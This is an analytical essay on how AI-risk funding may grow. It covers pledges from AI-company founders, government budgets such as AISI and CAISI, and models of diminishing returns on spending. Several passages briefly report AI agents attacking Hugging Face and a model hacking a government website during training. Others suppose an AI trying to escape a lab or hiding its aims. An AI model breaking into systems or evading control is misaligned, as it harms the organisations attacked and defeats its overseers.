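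Anthropic's founders and employees are more likely to care about AI risk. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, has written that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to nonprofits that review AI companies' safety claims. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference early in 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined. But Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November, and most of them may have different priorities. Health and animal charities also hope to receive some of this money. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one Anthropic co-founder is about to give to a savings programme for American children.

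A rough calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. It starts with $225 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees, including the match, and $295 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation or promised to the Public Benefit Fund. It then multiplies each sum by four factors. Every factor in the table is the author's assumption.

| Author's assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
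| **Founders and employees ($225 billion)** | | | |
| Share value, relative to the starting figure | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Portion of pledges kept | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Years over which they give the money | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Portion going to AI risk | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Result, $ billion a year | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| **OpenAI Foundation and Public Benefit Fund ($295 billion)** | | | |
| Share value, relative to the starting figure | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
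| Portion they give away | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Years over which they give the money | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Portion going to AI risk | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Result, $ billion a year | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| **Total AI risk spending, $ billion a year** | **0.3** | **3.1** | **14** |

In the middle case, founders and employees honor half of their $225 billion in pledges and give that money over 15 years, which is $7.5 billion a year. A fifth of that is $1.5 billion a year. The calculation spreads the money evenly, though real giving would probably start slowly.

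If every other donor kept giving at the 2026 rate, Manifund's total of $1.85 billion would be almost unchanged in the low case, about 2.5 times as large in the middle case, and more than eight times as large in the high case.

Donors give about $18 billion a year to all causes in the middle case and about $57 billion in the high case. Ransohoff's 10% payout rate now implies a total close to the high case, in which only about a quarter of the money goes to AI risk.

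The high estimate is more than forty times the low one, and no single assumption accounts for most of the difference. The assumptions are also linked. If AI advances very quickly, Anthropic's shares will probably rise, and its donors may give sooner and worry more about catastrophe. If progress stalls, the reverse could happen on all three. This makes the extreme cases more likely than they would be if the assumptions were independent. It also means the money is most likely to arrive when AI risk looks most urgent.

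Even generous donors would probably have little effect on spending in 2026, and the largest gifts are very unlikely to come before mid-2027. The first useful evidence will be how the founders use the $2 billion from the offering and whether they move shares into charitable funds when the first restrictions lift in the spring.

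## Whether governments, companies and the public will take up the work

Spending on AI risk could also grow without more philanthropy. AI systems are becoming visibly more powerful, and in 2026 some broke into other organisations' computers. Governments and AI companies have far more money than donors, and they have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. If Karnofsky was right that many people would work on the risks once transformative AI was very close, much of the work donors pay for now would have happened later without them.

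What governments and companies fund also matters. A billion dollars of public money to protect hospitals from hackers would barely affect the value of a grant for research on whether AI systems deceive their developers.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

The best-known reason to doubt that society will respond in time comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

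Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be many signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, but none that would make everyone agree it was near. Experts can always say that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for everyone to agree will act, at best, when it is "too late to help much", a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted.

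An accident could make people act on AI risk even if they don't agree that AGI is near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a lab as an example of such a "warning shot". A gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People have never agreed on any such test, and AI has passed many of the proposed ones, including chess and Go, without convincing most people that AGI was imminent.

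### What followed the warnings of 2026

There were several warning shots in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes two later scares. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

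AI companies reacted fastest. OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in August, then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models in September. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Pauses can delay products, so they are better evidence of concern than public statements. But each company decides for itself when to restart, and a pause doesn't by itself fund safety research.

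There was much less agreement on what to do next. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump and six technology companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed at the time never to "stifle" AI.

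Yudkowsky was right that disagreement would persist, but it did less to prevent action than his argument suggests. Two of the leading companies delayed valuable work while their rivals and the president doubted the need for a slowdown. Nobody can say yet whether the two companies acted early enough.

Public concern was already widespread before these incidents. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 but slightly below the 52% it found in 2023. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. These polls don't measure how people reacted to the break-ins, and "concern" covers jobs, privacy and much else. But they suggest that politicians could support safety spending without much risk of losing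 votes.

### What governments spend

Britain has made the largest new commitment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million (about $160 million) for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models before companies release them. The plan's "AI security" spending totals £415 million, but only the £120 million clearly counts as AI risk spending. Most of the rest pays for using AI to detect disease outbreaks, or to find and fix weaknesses in the country's computer systems. That work could limit the damage if someone misused AI, but it would be useful even if AI systems posed no danger themselves.

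A smaller item in the same budget is more directly concerned with AI risk. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. A year earlier, few people would have seen a need for such a unit.

AISI also runs a fund for outside researchers. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Several philanthropic funders also contributed, so adding the whole fund to a total for philanthropy would count their money twice. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though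 it expects to offer other academic grants.

The United States spends much less on its equivalent of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its budget as $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The Hugging Face attack strengthened his case, and he cited it at a hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed its role. But he had already proposed the $100 million, and withdrawn the proposal, at the committee's session the month before.

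Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI also faces political obstacles. The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models. A larger budget would help CAISI hire testers, but it wouldn't ensure that officials use their findings.

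AI Forge, a research programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), comes closest to the technical work that donors fund. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system), control, and robustness against attack. NSF says it wants AI that is more reliable in high-stakes settings and that its operators can understand.

National security concerns were enough to start the programme without an accident. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and says that a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026 helped to shape its research agenda.

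AI Forge's eventual size is still unclear. Granted AI (2026), a company that helps people apply for grants, says AI Forge plans to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million each, for projects lasting up to a year. Almeida (2026), in *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum*, noted that it launched without a total budget. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

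The European Union's AI Office enforces the bloc's AI law, which includes rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them work on safety, because the office also promotes the use of AI.

A rough estimate of government spending by Britain and the United States combined is $160–330 million a year. It assumes that AISI's existing budget is six times CAISI's current $10 million, and that AI Forge makes 10–20 awards a year at $2 million each. The low end spreads Britain's new £160 million over three years and keeps CAISI's budget flat, while the high end assumes that Britain spends the new money in one year and that CAISI's budget doubles. Even the high figure is less than a fifth of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expected to give in 2026. The estimate leaves out the EU, other countries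 and any secret military work, so the true total for governments is higher. But donors appear to outspend governments on this problem by a wide margin, which is unusual for a threat to public safety.

### Company money and the equilibrium argument

The equilibrium argument assumes that companies fund safety work for commercial reasons, and keep increasing that funding until the next dollar would earn them at least as much if spent on making their AI more capable.

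Suppose a company would spend $100 million on safety work by itself, and a donor then pays for $10 million of research the company would have wanted anyway. The company can cut its own safety spending to $90 million and get the same protection. Total safety work then stays at $100 million, and the company has an extra $10 million for building more powerful AI. If the company has a use for only 40% of the donated research, it cuts its safety budget by $4 million and total safety work rises by $6 million. Donations therefore add more to total safety work when they fund research with less commercial value.

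Some evidence supports the starting assumption, such as Anthropic's statement that its own safety research has commercial value. But many national security problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial applications, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their own models. Credits cost a company less than their face value and encourage people to use its products.

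It is much harder to check whether companies cut their budgets when donors step in, because they publish little about what they spend. OpenAI made the most specific promise. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share. The large companies also have a joint fund for outside research, which Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts at more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. The fund's most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025.

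A full offset is unlikely in practice, because a company may never hear about a small grant or may take years to use the research. Outside work can also make companies spend more. According to Transformer, the official documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Once the public knows about a flaw, the company has a stronger commercial reason to fix it.

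The second part of the equilibrium argument is that accidents serve as warning signs. After an accident, companies, governments and the public worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort prevents further accidents, so people relax and effort falls again. A donation that prevents small accidents may therefore achieve little in the long run, because it also removes the pressure that would have led others to act. It might even do harm if it prevents a frightening but contained incident that would have led to a good treaty.

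This is a poor reason to let small accidents happen. Nobody knows in advance which accidents will stay small, and the Hugging Face attack has so far led to voluntary promises and modest budgets, not a treaty. Society's response to accidents can also fail just when people need it most, because an AI system that hides its real aims gives no warning signs, and one that can no longer be stopped gives them too late. Donors should instead value work whose benefits don't depend on whether the next accident happens, such as research on how countries could check that others are keeping to an AI treaty.

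### Which work will happen anyway

Companies will very likely pay to stop their current products from misbehaving in public. This includes training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, protecting models from thieves and keeping agents inside their test environments. The break-ins have made this work more valuable to them. A donor can still improve it, for instance by paying an independent group to check it, but a grant for a technique that an AI company would have developed a few months later achieves very little.

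Governments seem likely to pay for testing new models and for university research with a use in national security. AISI, CAISI and AI Forge all fit this pattern. But CAISI's budget is tiny and AI Forge had no projects by late summer, so for now governments are likely to pay for only some of this work. A donor could reasonably fund a good interpretability researcher today while expecting public money to cover more of this work within a few years.

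Governments and companies are much less likely to pay for work that has no customer or that makes powerful people uncomfortable. Companies have little reason to fund campaigns for stricter regulation of themselves, and governments rarely pay people to criticise their policies. Research that would matter only for AI far more capable than today's brings in no revenue now, and officials may struggle to justify funding it. Public agencies also tend to favour universities and established researchers, so training programmes outside universities and people without the usual credentials may have to rely on donors. The Alignment Project, a government-led fund that supports alignment research across many disciplines, is a partial exception.

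Campaigning also faces an equilibrium problem, because companies can lobby harder in response. Extra lobbying would weaken the campaigns' effect, but it would cost the companies money, and they may struggle to cancel out that effect when the public already disagrees with them.

### How public attention fades

Whether public money lasts depends partly on how long people stay interested. The political economist Anthony Downs thought that they rarely do. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" that most American domestic problems go through:

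1. **Before the public notices:** Experts may be alarmed, but hardly anyone else is.
2. **Alarm and enthusiasm:** A dramatic event makes the problem famous, and people feel confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. **Counting the cost:** They learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from people who benefit from the way things are.
4. **Decline:** Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer problem attracts their attention.
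5. **Afterwards:** Interest stays low, with occasional revivals.

Downs observed that agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm almost always survive it, so problems that have been through the cycle usually get more attention and effort than they did before. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty and which still existed after poverty had faded as a public issue. Governments also tend to create and reorganise agencies at the peak of public concern or just after it, so a donor who wants a strong AI agency has limited time to push for one.

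According to Downs, problems are most likely to go through the cycle if they hurt a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his article, adds that only the economy stays a concern year after year in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem.

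AI risk fits Downs's first two conditions well, since few people have been harmed so far, while AI companies, their shareholders and hundreds of millions of users benefit from rapid progress. It fits the third badly, because AI is exciting and each new model brings it back into the news. Downs also thought that a problem is usually at its worst before the public notices it, whereas the danger from AI will probably grow as the systems improve. So several shorter waves of alarm, each following an incident or an impressive new model, seem more likely than one wave that fades for good. Critics of Downs have argued more generally that he neglected the ways attention can last.

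### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and the climate

Philanthropic funding to reduce a danger can fall while the danger grows, as happened in nuclear security. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding this work, and made its last grants over the next few years. Its exit cut philanthropic funding for the field from roughly $50 million a year to about $30 million. No donor of similar size quickly replaced it, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and made nuclear threats.

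The US government spends more than $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but that money didn't replace the lost MacArthur grants. It mostly pays for practical work such as securing dangerous materials, whereas MacArthur had supported independent experts who could criticise official policy. AI risk could end up in the same position, with large public budgets for testing and very little money for critics of government policy.

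COVID-19 was a far bigger warning than any AI accident so far. It killed more than a million Americans and disrupted almost everyone's life. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded the plan. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, created in 2022 to help close that gap, raised about $2 billion in its early years.

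Governments spent enormous sums on COVID-19, then lost interest in preventing the next pandemic. A serious AI accident could have the same effect, with most of the money going to repairs and compensation. Some supporters of pandemic preparedness think well-funded lobby groups with plans ready before the virus arrived would have achieved more. Six years after COVID-19 began, Britain's new £165 million biosecurity programme gave disease surveillance new money as part of an AI package. This fits another of Downs's observations, that parts of a faded problem can become attached to whatever issue replaces it.

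Funding for work on climate change has lasted much better. The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate philanthropy, estimates that foundations' giving to limit climate change rose from about $0.9 billion in 2015 to almost $5 billion in 2023. Donations are now a tiny part of total climate investment, which the Climate Policy Initiative put at about $1.9 trillion worldwide in 2023, from governments, companies and households.

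Most of that investment goes to things people want for other reasons, such as electricity, cars and efficient buildings. Solar panels became cheap enough that people would buy them for the electricity alone. Some AI safety work could attract money in the same way, because businesses will pay for agents that reliably do what they are told. But climate campaigners also spent decades building public support, and emissions are easy to measure, so governments can set targets and check whether they are met. Nobody can yet measure how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe, which makes it much easier to spend money on work that only appears to make AI safer.

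### How much money is likely to last

Government spending on AI risk will probably keep growing even if public attention fades, because AISI, CAISI and AI Forge all have a national security purpose that should protect them. They could also grow very quickly. Raising CAISI's budget tenfold, to $100 million, would add a trivial amount to federal spending. A much worse accident could persuade Congress to spend billions, though the history of pandemic funding suggests that donors shouldn't count on that.

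Much of the new public money will probably go to cybersecurity, biosecurity and testing, so private grants for that work are the most likely to matter less in a few years. The new money should do little to reduce the value of independent criticism, policy advocacy and long-term research, and it may make some advocacy more valuable. A group that persuades Congress to give CAISI another $90 million a year, or the authority to publish its own findings, could achieve far more than the group's budget would suggest.

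## How the value of an extra dollar falls as spending grows

A donor who expects AI risk spending to triple still needs to know how much less good the next dollar will do. A simple formula makes the answer depend on a single number:

marginal value = k × S^(−η)

S is total spending on AI risk, and η (eta) is the elasticity, which sets how steeply the value of the next dollar falls as S grows. The constant k sets the overall level of that value and equals the good the next dollar would do if S were one unit, such as $1 million. A worse danger or more promising research would mean a higher k.

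If spending grows by a factor of g, marginal value changes by a factor of g^(−η), whatever k is. This is useful because nobody knows k, but it holds only if k stays constant as spending grows, and many things could change k.

If η is 0, each dollar does as much good as the one before. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, so doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar.

The table shows how much of a dollar's original value remains after spending grows by three different amounts. The 3.3-fold rise (3.27 before rounding) comes from Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026, and the 2.5-fold rise is the more cautious estimate. The 46-fold rise is roughly the growth since 2019.

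| η | Spending grows 2.5-fold | Spending grows 3.3-fold | Spending grows 46-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 17% | 0.3% |

Suppose a dollar for AI risk did ten times as much good in 2025 as a dollar for the best alternative, and nothing changed in 2026 except that AI risk spending grew 3.3-fold. The AI dollar would then do 5.5 times as much good as the alternative if η is 0.5, and 1.7 times as much if η is 1.5, so it would still be the better use of money in both cases. But if the tenfold lead dates from 2019, AI risk is still ahead in 2026 only if η is about 0.5. With an η of 1, the AI dollar would now do about a fifth as much good as the alternative. Over several years, the value of η affects the comparison far more than any dispute about whose grants to count.

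The value of η also determines whether there is a limit to how much good the field could do. If η is 0.5, quadrupling total spending doubles the total good. If η is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, without limit. If η is 1.5, the field is running out of useful things to buy, and all further spending could do at most twice as much good as the current budget would if every dollar in it did as much good as the latest one.

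### Why returns might be logarithmic

The value of an extra dollar falls partly because funders take the best opportunities first. Suppose a field has 20 problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, 20 that cost $1 million and 20 that cost $10 million, and that solving any of them does the same amount of good. Funders who start with the cheapest will spend $2 million on the first batch, $20 million on the second and $200 million on the third. Total spending therefore has to grow about tenfold to solve each further batch, and the value of a dollar falls about tenfold each time.

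Cotton-Barratt showed that the result also holds for less neat numbers. For it to hold, the costs of the problems must range fairly evenly over several factors of ten, and the benefits of solving them must be broadly similar in size and not strongly linked to difficulty.

Even if funders don't know which problems are easy and divide their money equally among all of them, the easy ones still get solved first. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total resources rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4. These results correspond to an η of about 0.9 and 0.5. With 200 problems, the value fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, which is almost logarithmic.

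The slower fall happens because the problems in the model run out, so each remaining one gets more money. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like this, because research usually raises more questions than it settles. That doubt seems right for AI risk, where each new generation of AI models brings new behaviour to explain.

The assumption about similar benefits is harder to accept. Some people think one breakthrough, such as a reliable way to give an AI system the goals its designers intend, would matter more than everything else the field could produce. They see AI risk as closer to a single problem of unknown difficulty.

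Logarithmic returns can arise in that case too. Cotton-Barratt imagined a problem that stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches some threshold, and then is solved. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten. If it is equally likely to fall within any doubling of spending between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y, then the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is:

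chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If solving the problem could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. An extra $1 million raises the chance by about 1 in 9,200 when total spending is $1 billion, and by half as much at $2 billion, so η is 1. The problem is all or nothing, and the curve is smooth only because people are uncertain how much solving it would cost.

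Those are the odds before any work begins. If the field has spent $1 billion without solving the problem, the solution must cost more than that, and the next $1 million has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of succeeding. After $10 billion without success, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Spending has grown tenfold, but the value of a dollar has fallen only fivefold, which corresponds to an η of 0.7. The value falls less than tenfold because ruling out lower costs narrows the range in which the true cost could lie.

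This result depends on being sure that $100 billion would be enough. Cotton-Barratt's other version of the model has no upper limit, and η stays at exactly 1 after any number of failures. Both versions assume that a solution exists. Anyone who suspects that the problem can't be solved should suspect it more after each failure, which raises η.

Failure can also mean either that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad, as Wu points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. If the approach was bad, its failure is little evidence about whether a different one would work, and an extra dollar may achieve much more if spent on a new approach.

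The argument from ignorance applies only when people don't know how difficult a problem is. When COVID-19 appeared, everyone could see that raising a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would not protect billions of people, while a budget thousands of times larger might. Some AI risk work is equally predictable. For example, a funder can estimate quite well how much it would cost to run a training course for another 100 people.

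Evidence from other fields gives some support for logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that major scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because exponentially growing resources take about the same time to double each time, and each doubling would produce the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern in US drug approvals, though he acknowledged that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

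The most relevant finding for AI risk is probably one he cites from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young fields, which corresponds to an η of 0.5. AI risk is a young field, so this is a reason to expect the value of an extra dollar to fall more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns. It's a weak reason, because the finding is about the number of good researchers, not how much progress they made.

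### Yearly spending or accumulated work

S can mean what the field spends in a year, or everything it has ever spent. The two can be very different in a field that has grown as quickly as this one.

If spending had always grown at the 55% a year estimated for 2019–2025, total spending through 2025 would be about $1.6 billion. As a check, the same growth rate implies about $420 million through 2022. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, estimated about $365 million by October 2022, of which $198 million went to research and $167 million to gaining influence over how AI is developed.

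The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would bring the accumulated total to about $3.4 billion, so more than half of all the money the field has ever received would have come in a single year. Yearly spending would grow 3.3-fold, but the accumulated total would grow only 2.2-fold. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would keep 46% of its value if returns depend on the accumulated total, and 31% if they depend on yearly spending.

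The difference is larger when a donor compares AI risk with an older cause. The US government spends more than $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which is similar to what donors expect to give to AI risk in 2026, so the two causes look about equally crowded by yearly budget. But if the government had spent an average of $1 billion a year for 30 years, the accumulated total would be $30 billion, almost nine times the total for AI risk.

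Whether to measure accumulated or yearly spending depends on what the money buys. Accumulated spending is the better measure for research, because results last, and once someone has solved an easy problem, later donors face a harder one. For briefing politicians, yearly spending is better, because a group that briefs them this year will have to brief their successors, and it competes for attention mainly with other groups doing so at the same time.

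Most work falls in between, because its value fades. Cook guessed that research on AI safety loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in less than three years as staff leave and new companies overtake old ones. He also guessed that if human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2050, only 1–30% of the research on today's language models will still be useful. When work goes out of date that fast, most of the accumulated total that still matters comes from recent spending.

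The choice also affects how strongly diminishing returns favour giving early. If returns depend on yearly spending, a dollar given in 2024 did more good than a dollar given in 2026 because others gave less that year. If returns depend on accumulated work and the work lasts, both dollars add to the same total by the time dangerous AI arrives. The early donor funded a better project, but a later donor would otherwise have funded it. On this view, early money is worth more only if dangerous AI arrives before the later money can be used, or if early work makes later work more productive.

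There can also be large differences within the field that a single total doesn't show. Coefficient Giving says outside donors can find unusually good funding opportunities partly because its main funder, Good Ventures, isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. If most of the new $1.3 billion goes to technical research, the value of an extra dollar for political advocacy may hardly fall. For a donor considering a particular kind of work, S should be the spending on that work and on anything that could replace it.

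### Where the curve breaks down

The formula can't be right for very small sums. It implies that the value of the next dollar grows without limit as S approaches zero, but the first $100 given to a new field achieves almost nothing. Small budgets often have increasing returns. Five researchers can check each other's work and share an office, a manager and computing power, so the fifth salary may buy more progress than the first. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with a routine part of known cost. The task can't succeed until there is enough money for the routine part.

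AI risk as a whole passed this stage long ago, but some areas within it have not. If only two people are working out how countries could verify an AI treaty, hiring a third could easily raise the value of hiring a fourth.

Political campaigns have thresholds. A bill that falls one vote short usually changes nothing, so if a campaign needs $10 million to win, the first $9 million may be worthless without the last million. But nobody knows exactly how much money winning will take. If the amount could be anything from $1 million to $100 million, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range, then each doubling of the budget adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and returns are logarithmic again. The threshold matters when donors know roughly where it is, such as late in a close campaign. An extra dollar is then worth far more than in a campaign that is almost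 certain to win or lose.

Some work is worthless unless it is finished. Two years of funding for a three-year project may produce no usable result, and a method for controlling an AI system is no help if it is ready a year after the system escapes. The last payment for such a project can therefore be worth more than all the earlier ones. These jumps in value tend to average out across hundreds of grants, so they matter more to a donor with $50,000 to give than to a forecast for the whole field. That donor may do best to fund the last part of a project's budget, or to promise money on the condition that others supply the rest.

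Grants can also do harm, but the formula can't show this because k × S^(−η) is always positive. Cook and Corlouer mention that spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in more powerful systems. One critic of Coefficient Giving called its old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The risk of harm probably rises as budgets grow, because funders move on to more doubtful projects once they have paid for the clearly good ones. If one in ten of these later grants does as much harm as each of the others does good, their average value is a fifth lower than if they all did good.

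Sensible funders stop before extra spending does net harm. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, said in 2023 that it would refuse projects it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had.

### What evidence there is on η

Published models of AI risk spending mostly assume a value for η. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison of early and late AI scenarios assumed logarithmic returns. Cook and Corlouer also chose their numbers, which need converting because they use η for a different quantity. In their main model, research grows each year in proportion to yearly spending raised to the power of 0.3. The research added by the next dollar is therefore proportional to spending raised to the power of −0.7, so η as used here is 0.7 for research. It is 0.8 for influence.

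| | Cook's best guess for η | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.7 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Influence | 0.8 | 0.5–0.9 |

If spending grows 3.3-fold, these best guesses leave the next dollar with about 44% of its former value for research and 39% for influence. The narrow intervals aren't evidence against an η of 1 or more, because the model's equation uses a positive power of spending, which always gives an η below 1. Cook also says he spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each input, "sometimes no more".

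Their model also scores each possible budget for the field by roughly the chance that human-level AI goes well, with less weight on successes in the distant future. The score is 9% if the field has $400 million to spend over time, 32% with $4 billion and 67% with $40 billion. The average value of an extra dollar falls about sixfold from the first of these tenfold increases to the second, which again gives an η of about 0.8. This result follows from the same guesses, so it isn't independent evidence. But it shows that the model's S-shaped success curve, which is steepest in the middle, doesn't produce increasing returns to money over this range.

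The most concrete evidence comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which in August 2023 described fictional grants, based on real applications, that it would make only if its budget for the next six months reached a given level.

| Six-month budget | A grant that becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety organisation |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to try a new approach to interpretability for a year |
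| $5 million | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research area, after an earlier grant produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers don't think is very impactful |

The grants clearly get less impressive, but the list doesn't show by how much. The largest budget is 100 times the smallest, so a dollar for the student's trip does a hundredth as much good as a dollar for the contractor if η is 1, and a tenth as much if η is 0.5. Either value of η is defensible.

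The fund's scores don't settle the question either. Its managers rated applications from −5 to +5, and the score needed for a grant rose from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 by August 2023. But managers used the scores mainly to judge whether an application would pass, and took little care over those far above or below the line, so treating the scores as amounts of good would give an unreliable estimate of η. The list also depends on the number and quality of applications staying the same, and it covers only one small fund. If the LTFF doubled its budget, total AI risk spending would barely change, and some of the extra projects it funded might have found money elsewhere.

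*The grant decision boundary*, a later Long-Term Future Fund post about applications near its funding cutoff, says extra donations would pay for projects of "similar or slightly lower quality" to those the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. That is useful to someone giving $10,000, but it is consistent with almost any rate of decline in the value of extra spending. If a budget grows by 10%, the value of the next dollar falls by 5% with an η of 0.5 and by 13% with an η of 1.5, and most people would call either result "slightly lower".

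The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), came closer to measuring how the value of an extra dollar falls. After FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell, it ranked nearly all the grants it had made over the previous 18 months to reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from pandemics. It sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next million. It then raised its bar for funding, and estimated in early 2023 that about 55% of the money it had given would have met the new bar.

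We could estimate η from a cut of that size if we knew how much better the worst grant above the new bar was than the worst grant above the old one. The grant at the new bar should be 1.3 times as good if η is 0.5, 1.8 times if η is 1 and 2.5 times if η is 1.5. But Open Philanthropy only ranked the grants. It said it had tried to estimate the value of each dollar but didn't trust the results enough to act on them, so it chose a bar that would keep spending at a sustainable level. Outsiders working from public lists of grants are unlikely to produce better estimates than the field's best-informed funder.

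Coefficient Giving's more recent statements are harder to interpret. In May 2026, a commenter on its post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some groups could spend more in ways that did net good, "but not above our ROI bar on the current margin". The funder's bar was therefore still well above zero after years of rapid growth. But the post also says that money was going unspent because there were too few staff to assess grants, so a project might have gone unfunded, whatever its quality, because nobody had time to look at it.

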